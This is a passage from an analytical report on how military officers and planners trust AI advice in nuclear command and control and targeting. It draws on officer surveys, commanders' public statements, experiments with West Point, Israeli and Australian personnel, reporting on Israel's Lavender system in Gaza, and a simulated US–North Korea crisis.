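The Finnish officers also became more favorable toward AI between 2023 and 2025. In a marked change from 2023, most responses in 2025 opposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring, often on the grounds that such a limit would give adversaries an advantage. The two years presumably involved different groups of students, so some of the change may reflect who was on the course. The officers were still reluctant to let AI give orders to soldiers, mainly because they thought a human should be responsible for the use of lethal force. A few were less concerned about situations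 with only one realistic course of action, because they thought an AI could then give the order as well as a person could.

That exception could matter for nuclear decisions. Under severe time pressure, a leader or adviser may believe that only one option is realistic, even when waiting is still possible. Officers who would normally insist on human judgment might then think there is little left for a human to decide.

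Finland has no nuclear weapons, and evidence from nuclear-armed states other than the United States is very limited. Lushenko cites Miron and colleagues (2025) as showing that senior British officers judge AI by much the same factors as American officers do. But the work he lists is titled *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, which suggests that it studies technologies that enhance soldiers' abilities rather than AI advice. It is therefore doubtful support for his claim, and there is no clearly usable survey of British officers.

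None of the surveys discussed here covers officers in Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Those countries' armed forces may have run their own surveys, published or not. Turunen and Keinonen say there is little public research on officers' attitudes, and the two earlier studies they compare with their own come from the United States and Australia. American results are a weak substitute because an officer's attitude may depend on how much the military tolerates dissent, how well its warning systems have performed and how much time its leaders expect to have to decide.

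### Practitioners' views on nuclear AI

The only survey here with detailed nuclear questions included many people who were not officers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American officials, officers and outside experts, conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Forty-two of them answered the optional section on nuclear weapons, and most of those 42 specialized in defense or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

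Half of the 42 respondents thought the risks of adding current or near-term AI to NC3 outweighed the benefits. Another 21% viewed the addition positively, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. When asked to rank the dangers, 62% put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. Just over half chose the difficulty of understanding how a system reached its output. Since 62% is only about 26 people, modest differences between the percentages mean little.

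Respondents' trust depended on the type of AI and its task. Several said that they might come to trust systems whose reasoning a person can trace, but not generative AI, which produces text or images. One pointed out that operators under extreme time pressure would have no reliable way to confirm an AI assessment before a nuclear decision. Respondents trusted AI only for protective functions, and their trust collapsed when the AI would exercise command authority.

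Of all respondents, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control NC3 autonomously. Someone could consistently hold both views and still expect a president to follow an AI-generated assessment in nearly every case.

The survey is limited as evidence about nuclear officers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, and they acknowledge that this probably overrepresented people already interested in AI risk. They also asked about automation bias as a general danger, not whether respondents thought they were prone to it themselves. An officer could rank it as the greatest risk in NC3 and still feel confident of spotting a bad recommendation.

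### From survey answers to behavior under stress

Survey answers are probably most useful for predicting decisions that officers make calmly and with information about the system available. Officers who help write the requirements for planning software work in roughly these conditions. The surveys suggest they would ask for high accuracy, evidence of testing and a human with the authority to overrule the software. They might also oppose a system that lacked these features, although the gap between support and trust means some would approve it anyway.

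The survey answers are a weaker guide to what a warning officer would do with three minutes to decide. Lushenko concedes that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His respondents also had complete descriptions of each system, while a warning officer may not know how accurate the software is against an unfamiliar missile.

Officers may also give the answers they think their profession expects. Lushenko thinks this pressure is probably strong in the military, where leaders set the culture. A conjoint experiment reduces it by varying nine features at once, so respondents cannot easily tell which answer would look best. A direct question about whether humans should decide to use nuclear weapons does not reduce this pressure. The near-unanimous answer matches official US policy, which respondents would have known.

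Danger may change how officers feel about automation. Lushenko describes earlier research by Schneider and Macdonald, who found that troops who help direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. If warning officers reacted the same way, they would rely on AI less in a crisis than their peacetime answers suggest. But the laboratory evidence on time pressure suggests they would rely on it more. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to observe what people do with advice, as Samotin (2026) did in an experiment with 236 West Point cadets.

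The preference for human control, the attitude these surveys find most consistently, could lead officers to monitor AI less closely. In Lushenko's experiment, average trust in the AI rose when it shared control with a human, and people who trust a system more tend to monitor it less. A warning officer might therefore check an AI alert less carefully because the procedure requires human approval, even if that officer is the one who must approve it.

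## Do nuclear commanders and planners treat AI as an aid or a crutch?

Surveys reveal little about the people who run US nuclear forces, but several of them have said publicly what they want from AI. They mostly describe an aid that would save their staffs time while humans keep making the decisions. These statements are good evidence of what the military will try to buy but weaker evidence of how planners will treat the software, because commanders speak publicly partly to win over Congress and industry and to calm fears about AI.

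### What commanders want from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave the clearest account of AI in planning in *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the president asked for a way to carry out a decision, Cotton wanted to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours, but he did not want a machine to present them. He expected AI to help his planners use data that they cannot currently process.

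Cotton's comparison fits slower crises best, when planners who draft faster could have more time to examine the draft. With missiles already on the way, the commander would brief the president from prepared options. But the same tool would also let planners produce new options during an attack, when they could hardly examine them.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has described planning tools already in use. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reports that Strategic Command and Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment, increasingly use AI to plan routes and manage assets. These are logistics tasks and don't include choosing nuclear targets. For nuclear forces, Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about technology and to keep a human in the loop. Still, the head of Transportation Command said its AI-assisted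 options help Correll develop his plans sooner. Strategic Command's planners may therefore start from options that another command's software helped produce.

Cotton also wanted AI to speed up intelligence products and reports on the status of his forces. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (2024), he urged the military to enter as little data by hand as possible. Correll went further in August 2026. He said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, and that other tools can quickly model missions for leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

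Other officers have more technical uses in mind. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covers a panel of three of them. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and identify cybersecurity trends. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (2026), Neuman's commander, General Stephen Davis, told the Senate that the command was adopting machine learning to detect and resist attacks on its networks. He also mentioned a new tool that merges older mission planning systems, but did not describe it as AI.

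None of these officers wants AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have said less about its role in warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that AI could change how existing systems process, verify and present information. Correll's early flags would blur the line between intelligence and warning. If software flagged unusual activity at a missile base, intelligence analysts would see the flag first, but commanders might put forces on alert because of it. Cotton seemed aware of this problem in 2024, when he called for research into the indirect ways AI could enter nuclear decisions.

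### What the human would do

All these officers promise a role for humans, but the roles differ in what they demand of an officer.

| Human role | Who described it | What the person needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Gebara, speaking of the president | Authority, and good reason to believe the warning and the options | Staff pass on a false warning or leave out a better option |
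| Make sure the data are right | Neuman | The original data and a way to detect tampering | Correct data lead to a bad recommendation |
| Notice when software behaves unexpectedly | Cotton | Experience of how the software normally behaves | The output is wrong but looks normal |
| Use judgment, with AI in support | Correll | Planning skill, time and other sources | The officer has too little time and defers to the software |

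Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told the same panel that the human making the decision would always be the president. His assurance does not cover the staff who advise the president.

Neuman gave the human a much smaller job, saying at one point that the human should "really just be" there to inform and to make sure the transmitted data are exactly right. He was talking about communications, where this makes sense because someone can confirm that the order that arrived matches the one the president sent. It would be a poor description of a planner's job, because a planner could confirm every target coordinate and still recommend a strike that would kill far more people than the president intended.

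Even checking the data may be hard. Neuman wants AI to route messages because a human operator could not tell which pathways an enemy had compromised. He also wants a human in the loop because corrupted data could make the AI's output unreliable. An officer who relies on the AI for routing could catch such errors only with a check that does not depend on the AI, such as confirmation through a separate channel.

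Annett and Giordano, in *Losing the Loop*, are more optimistic about AI that only analyzes data and makes recommendations. They hold that human judgment at this level remains "active, visible, and attributable." Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, was less sure that it remains attributable, although she was arguing for more AI in NC3 in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). When the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to a leader's picture of events and something went wrong, she said they could not.

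### How an aid could become a crutch

Critics of AI in planning can argue that planners will lose the ability to work without it. Planners who let software write the first draft get less practice at drafting, and newcomers may never learn. How quickly this happens would depend on how often they still work without the software. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the effect of generative AI on human thinking as "unexplored," even though the US Army has experimented with it in planning for several years.

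Staff shortages could make the problem worse, because a short-handed unit has more reason to rely on software and less time to practice without it. Davis reports that Global Strike Command has filled an average of only 80% of the posts in ten critical nuclear career fields, partly because Congress has funded new positions.

The software could also frame the choice. A commander who receives three AI-generated options can reject them all but may not think of a fourth that the software left out. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, warns that AI can produce plausible plans that hide where someone needs to exercise judgment. He is writing about military planning in general, but the danger applies to nuclear options too. For example, an estimate of civilian deaths might depend on an assumption about the wind. A planner who chose that assumption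 would know to mention it, but one who received only the finished estimate might not realize that it depended on one.

Speed is probably the most serious concern. Planning by hand is slow partly because people handle each piece of information, which gives them chances to notice mistakes. Software that drafts a plan in two minutes removes those chances, so checking becomes a separate job. The staff have 118 minutes for it if the president still allows two hours, but no time if the president has come to expect an answer in two minutes.

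Competition with other countries makes it harder to keep that time for checking. In June 2026 Correll praised AI for letting his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than adversaries can. Two months later, Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quoted his warning that adversaries could use AI in ways that compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation. A command that expects less time in a crisis has good reason to want faster tools, but it may use the time they save to act sooner.

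### Why current staff work needs improvement

Supporters of AI reply that the existing process already falls short of careful human judgment. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on the 2025 debate, describes military operations centers as sometimes clunky and antiquated, with officers typing in information or reading it out over secure phones. Mineiro argued that AI could classify a missile and work out its flight path sooner, giving the president more time to decide.

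Davis testified that an airman trained in coding wrote a single application to replace a large collection of outdated trackers, and that it saves Global Strike Command more than 10,000 hours of staff work a year. Davis does not describe this program as AI either, so some of the improvement Cotton wanted may require only better ordinary software.

Human error is another argument for automation. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing they were missing. Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the CSIS debate, cited this as a reason to doubt that the military could manage AI safely, but Chris Andrews, the discussant, suggested that an automated reminder might have helped. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful. A reminder to count the weapons is easy to test and does little harm if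 it goes off unnecessarily, unlike software that recommends a nuclear option.

The two speakers disagreed less than the debate format required. Mineiro admitted to exaggerating her position a little, and she did not expect AI to generate the nuclear response or replace rigorous planning. Scharre opposed the motion, but *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits a 2024 article in which he and Depp saw both opportunities and risks. In the debate, he accepted using AI to identify mobile missile launchers, because there are plenty of examples to learn from and a clear right answer. He rejected using it to predict a surprise attack, because there is no comparable data and the right answer depends heavily on context.

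Correll's early flags could fall on either side of this line. Software can learn from many images to count the launchers leaving a base, but it has few if any examples to learn from when judging whether they are leaving to attack. Scharre also doubted that predictions would give leaders more time if the leaders did not know whether to believe them. This is a strong objection to Mineiro's argument, because the minutes saved on analysis could go into arguing about the software.

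The supporters' reply is convincing about routine work such as tracking equipment and compiling reports. It is less convincing about planning, because planners who make mistakes when working by hand could still become so dependent on software that they miss its mistakes.

### Tests of dependence

To tell an aid from a crutch, outsiders would need to observe what the staff can do and what they usually do.

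An examiner could test whether the staff can produce the plan without the system by switching the software off without notice, setting the usual deadline and comparing the result with the staff's normal work. The deadline matters because a staff that needs two days to plan by hand has no real fallback in a crisis that allows two hours. The examiner would also have to decide how much software to switch off. Nuclear planners already use planning software, so working without an AI feature is a much easier test than working without any of it.

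How often officers change an AI's output is a poor measure of their reliance on it unless the examiner knows which outputs were wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 AI-drafted plans contain a serious error and the staff change five plans. They may have caught every error, or they may have altered five sound plans and approved all the bad ones. Similarly, a staff that changed nothing may have been careless, or the drafts may all have been good. An examiner could distinguish these cases by planting known errors in an exercise.

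**Do commanders and planners have a separate calculation to compare with the AI's?** A second calculation, like a second warning system, is useful only if it does not share the first one's data and assumptions. The AI's explanation of its own answer does not count because, as Scharre pointed out, a language model can give a reason for its output that is not the real cause.

None of the commanders' public statements answers these questions. In his testimony, Davis praised Global Strike Command's performance in the exercise Global Thunder 2026, in which crews readied bombers and launched an unarmed missile, but he did not say whether planners worked without their software, how often they corrected it or what they compared it with. Cotton told the CSIS audience that he had written a document on the dos and don'ts of AI for his command. It might require tests like these, but he did not describe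 its contents. Strategic Command may also have run such tests in secret.

Correll was talking about innovation in general when he said in August 2026 that the US should turn more of its new technology into capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without." The remark does sound like a request for a crutch, but a commander might also have good reason to refuse to deploy without radios. Such a refusal shows that the commander values the tool. It doesn't show that the staff would be helpless if the tool failed.

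Commanders and planners may also have had little time to become dependent on AI. Correll said in the same speech that the US was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, and in 2024 Cotton said that his command still struggled to make full use of its data. Some of the people closest to the weapons have not settled whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability* lists research questions from a missile wing and Global Strike Command's intelligence staff about what risks AI would bring to nuclear command and control, and where else it could safely help if the Air Force kept it out. Neuman, also from Global Strike Command, had told the 2025 panel that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3.

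### Claims about China and Russia

American officials have suggested that rival commanders may give AI more freedom. In August 2024, Cotton told reporters that US strategic forces prohibit AI from authorizing nuclear operations but that China and Russia may not have such a ban, according to The Washington Times (2024). At the same briefing, he suggested that the US might need larger nuclear forces to deter both countries, so he had an interest in stressing the threat. Mineiro said in the debate that Russia and China had invested heavily in AI and written about how they would use it strategically, but she quoted none of that writing.

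These claims are about what the two governments might permit, not what their officers trust. The same is true of the November 2024 agreement between President Xi Jinping and President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

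## Do military personnel follow AI advice when it is wrong?

In the few published experiments, military personnel mostly rejected wrong AI advice, or paid little attention to AI advice of any kind. Press reports from the war in Gaza, by contrast, describe officers approving AI-generated targets after seconds of checking. Both could be accurate, because participants in the experiments could examine some evidence themselves and nobody was pressing them for more targets.

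### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most detailed test of how future officers respond to wrong advice. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022 as part of a nine-country study of the public.

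Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After an initial answer, they usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The recommendations were right only about half the time, whatever the description.

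Five of the ten aircraft were easier to identify, and participants could check the advice against their guide. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was hidden, so participants could not verify the advice from the picture. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
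| Switched to match wrong advice (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted automation bias when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice (algorithm aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two pairs of figures for automation bias have different denominators. The lower pair appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, to about 8% and 18%. The higher pair comes from a regression that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age and sex. It is the better guide to what happens when a system fails. The cadets' figure is based on very few errors, but its 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% is still below the public's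 range of 15.0% to 21.3%.

The figures for algorithm aversion are less informative than they look. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they kept their first answer, and acknowledge that this measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in that answer. A bigger problem is that the counts appear to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

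By a rough estimate, the cadets were considerably more willing than the public to accept a correction, although the published rates of aversion are almost identical. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and switched their answers in about 29 of them. If their first answers were right as often as during practice (77%), the advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they accepted it in half of those. The public were right 52% of the time during practice, so by the same calculation the advice contradicted them in about 382 rounds. They switched in about 78 of those, or one in five. The estimate is uncertain because people may have done worse in the timed rounds than during practice.

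### Did military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because nobody in the experiment was randomly assigned to military training and the two groups differed in many other ways.

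The most important difference is probably skill. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from a system described as extensively tested, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which weakens this objection. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses every time has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

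Chatbots also became widely known between the two surveys, which could have changed what people expected of an AI adviser. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little. Even so, American students surveyed in the same year as the cadets would have been a closer comparison than people from nine countries. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those invited) and may have taken more care over a military task than civilians did.

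Learning about AI may not stop people from following its wrong advice. Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but in the regression this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Other parts of a cadet's education might still help, such as practice in making decisions under pressure. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now," so the result may not apply to serving officers.

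The experiment also found little evidence that people's opinions of AI predict their behavior. The cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but differed greatly in how often they followed wrong advice. The regression also found no link between people's general attitudes to AI and their errors.

Opinions of a particular system may matter more. The Houston Herald describes a simulation of lethal decisions in which people deferred more often to an AI partner they considered intelligent. The West Point cadets likewise switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference.

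Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had been told, but the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one, and they had no way to find that out. Official certification could influence a warning crew in the same way if the certified software had to assess a missile its testers had never considered.

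### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

In the Israeli experiments, by contrast, whether advice came from a human or a machine mattered a good deal. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (*Black Box Warfare*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts.

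*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans than from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

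Neither his summary nor the article's abstract gives the size of these effects. With so many participants, even a fairly small difference could be statistically significant. The size matters because a gap of thirty percentage points in approval would change how an army uses the system, while three would make little practical difference.

Approving fewer strikes shows good judgment only if the refused strikes are the bad ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, and officers approve 80 when the source is human but 70 when it is an AI. If the ten extra recommendations they refuse from the AI are all wrong, their skepticism prevents ten mistakes. If they refuse at random, about eight of those ten would have been sound. Shereshevsky compares approval by source, not by whether the recommendation was right, so his results show that officers trusted the AI less but don't show whether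 they judged its recommendations better.

Officers may have good reasons to trust AI advice less than human advice. They can question a human analyst and hold that person responsible, and they may have heard about mistakes by AI systems. Preferring human advice for these reasons is not necessarily algorithm aversion.

The comparison with human analysts also does not rule out automation bias. For example, an officer who approved 95% of human recommendations and 90% of AI recommendations would prefer humans but still accept nearly everything the AI proposed. To measure over-reliance directly, the researchers would have to include AI recommendations they knew were wrong and count how many participants approved them.

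The effect of explanation is similarly ambiguous. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. The study's abstract credits such features with "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But if participants simply became more willing to approve AI-sourced strikes, the extra detail could also have made them more willing to approve a mistaken one. Details help an officer catch an error only if they reveal it, and three accurate facts about a building would not reveal a wrong assumption about who was inside.

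The same reader also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If this applies to nuclear planners, their feelings after a first attack could affect how they judge both a retaliatory option and the software that drafted it.

### Australian cadets and AI labels

In an Australian simulation, AI advice made no detectable difference, whether it was right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each officer played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and clicked a mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively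 identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly.

In one set of clips, participants' accuracy depended far more on what the stranger was carrying. The statistical model's estimates imply that, in the sharper version of these clips, participants decided correctly about nine times in ten when he had a rifle but only about three times in ten when he had a camera. They were apparently shooting many people who posed no threat. Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes, so a lack of need for help doesn't fully explain why participants were indifferent to the labels.

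Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. The second explanation suggests that reliance might be higher when people can see only the AI's output.

With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a real effect. In the clips with the rifle and camera, correct labels at the higher resolution had an estimated effect of zero, but the margin of error was wide enough that they could have raised the odds of a correct decision by half or cut them by a third, relative to the average for those clips. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence that there was none.

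### Reports of rapid approval in Gaza

Accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza are the main reason to doubt that military personnel are as skeptical of AI advice as these experiments suggest. Much of the debate concerns Lavender, a program that estimates, as a percentage, how likely each person is to belong to a militant group. According to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call described the program after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers.

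Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* reports that an investigation found the Israeli military had used the AI system Lavender to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel ignored a false positive rate of 10%. If this means that one name in ten was wrong, the list included more than 3,000 people by mistake. One of Schneier's readers points out that *Black Box Warfare* repeats a figure of more than 37,000 targets and reports that operators approved some in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

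In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical article in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) emphasizes pressure from above. He cites an account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. After 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

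That averages one target every three and a half minutes, day and night. Several teams could work at once, and some targets presumably came from human analysts alone, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target. The evidence for very short checks is the officers' testimony.

Others dispute that testimony. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) maintain that highly trained people, not AI, make the decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). But that does not show how thoroughly those people check the AI's suggestions. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) reports that Israeli officers have said they sometimes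 defer to programs that suggest targets.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that procedures are thought to differ between sectors and commanders. Short checks could result from automation bias, pressure to produce targets or the rules themselves, and each would need a different remedy. If commanders decided that a certain score was enough for a strike, an officer who quickly approved a target above it was following the rules, and any excessive reliance on the AI came from the rules rather than the officer's judgment.

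The testimony is valuable because it concerns real decisions made under pressure. However, it comes from a handful of mostly anonymous officers, so it cannot show how often their colleagues followed wrong advice. Officers who speak to journalists may also be those most troubled by what they saw.

### Why both kinds of evidence could be right

The experiments and the reports from Gaza differ most obviously in what people could check. The cadets at West Point had a picture of the aircraft, and the Australians could see what the stranger was holding. An officer using Lavender had a score that summarized large amounts of surveillance data, which the officer could not have reviewed in 20 seconds. If people trust what they see over what a machine tells them, as Dobos and colleagues suggest, they may rely on the machine much more when they have no evidence of their own to compare with its advice.

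The volume of advice could matter as much as its source. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the targets identified by the human process but only half of the AI's, they would approve about 100 times as many strikes on the AI's advice, despite being far more skeptical of it.

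American targeting has also become faster. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War. Many of the people who once handled the information and might have noticed an error are no longer there. Critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

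Experience with the system could also explain some of the difference. Participants in the experiments had first encountered the AI only minutes earlier, whereas officers in Gaza could use the same programs for months. Complacency usually develops after a run of apparent successes, which an AI that is right half the time is unlikely to produce.

Expertise could also affect whether people follow AI advice. Hood (2023), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. Self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms, even though experienced professionals did better with AI that gave explanations. The recommendations concerned user-interface settings, a very different task from targeting. Still, the pattern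 would fit cadets who were good at recognizing aircraft and saw little reason to listen to the AI, and officers who had to judge a kind of data they did not understand.

Finally, people may behave more carefully when researchers are watching, as one of Schneier's readers suggests the Israeli participants did. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same officers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, then vary how many they had to process in an hour and whether they could see the evidence. If officers approved far more wrong targets as the workload grew, their skepticism in a quiet experiment would be weak evidence that they would be skeptical in a busy command center.

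### What separates these tasks from nuclear ones

The Israeli experiments come closest to nuclear planning, because participants judged a proposed strike and its likely civilian harm. They suggest that planners would be warier of a target generated by AI than of one proposed by a colleague, particularly if many civilians would die. But nearly every nuclear option could kill large numbers of people, so planners might stop treating heavy casualties as a reason for doubt and only compare the options with each other.

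The West Point task is more like a warning officer's because both involve classifying an object within a short time. The table compares what people in each task could check and what would happen if they rejected the advice.

| Task | What the person can check | What follows from rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft (West Point) | A picture and a guide to its features | The first answer stands |
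| Approving strikes (Israel) | An intelligence summary, with more detail in the second experiment | The strike does not go ahead |
| Deciding whether to shoot (Australia) | Video of the person | The participant decides from the video alone |
| Judging an AI attack warning | Satellite data, then radar some minutes later | A false alarm ends, or a real attack goes unreported |

Refusing a strike is usually safe, and the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, but a warning officer has no equivalent safe choice. The Israeli participants' caution toward AI might therefore carry over to decisions about whether to launch but not to decisions about whether to report.

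The AI's record would also be very different. Warning software that had been right about thousands of test launches would earn far more trust than an adviser that was wrong half the time. The problem would also be harder to define. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines can replace human decisions where problems are well defined and relevant data are plentiful, which is rare in military affairs. Deciding whether an unexplained flash means that another country has started a nuclear war is not a well-defined problem, unlike assessing an aircraft with three known features.

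Warning officers also work in teams and pass their judgments up a chain, but all three experiments tested people alone. A colleague might catch a mistake, or might assume that someone else had already checked. In the hardest West Point rounds, a feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. These rounds were the most like a satellite-only warning, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of their measure of automation bias.

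The experiment also could not test errors of omission. When participants received no advice, they could not revise their answers, so the results do not show whether the lack of AI advice made them less watchful. More generally, Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander, and skepticism about the advice on the screen does not protect against what the software has left out.

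## What happens when the advice concerns a nuclear attack?

Nobody can study decisions in a nuclear war directly, so researchers simulate them. In one experiment, people launched a nuclear strike more than three times as often when an AI with a good record advised it. In an exercise for officials and AI specialists, however, the players trusted human sources more than AI. The two studies' designs differ so much that these results do not necessarily conflict.

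### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* reports an undergraduate thesis experiment in which 113 people each read five scenarios about a crisis between the United States and North Korea. Each scenario listed 25 warning indicators. Some were reassuring and others alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea had switched to secret channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first.

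After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment. Tao presented it as the output of a language model trained on military data but had manipulated it. The supposed AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could see. In one group, its assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. In the other, it failed once by giving a clearly excessive warning in a low-risk scenario.

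The fifth scenario put participants in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. The indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Participants who launched | Launch rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliable in all four earlier scenarios | 11 of 35 | 31.4% |
| AI wrong in one earlier scenario | 4 of 44 | 9.1% |
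| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% |

Tao's summary gives the percentages but not the group sizes. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit all three percentages and add up to 113.

The result therefore depends on 18 launches. The reliable AI raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 40 points). In an exact test, which suits small samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With one fewer launch in the reliable group, that figure would have been about 6%, above the usual threshold for significance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a good record made people more likely to follow the AI, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

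The launch rate is also an imperfect measure of how much participants believed the AI. Participants typically launched once they thought an attack was about 61% likely, and their own risk estimates correctly predicted 89% of their launch decisions. The AI's estimate of 67% was just above that threshold. If the estimate had been 50%, participants might have believed it just as much and launched far less often.

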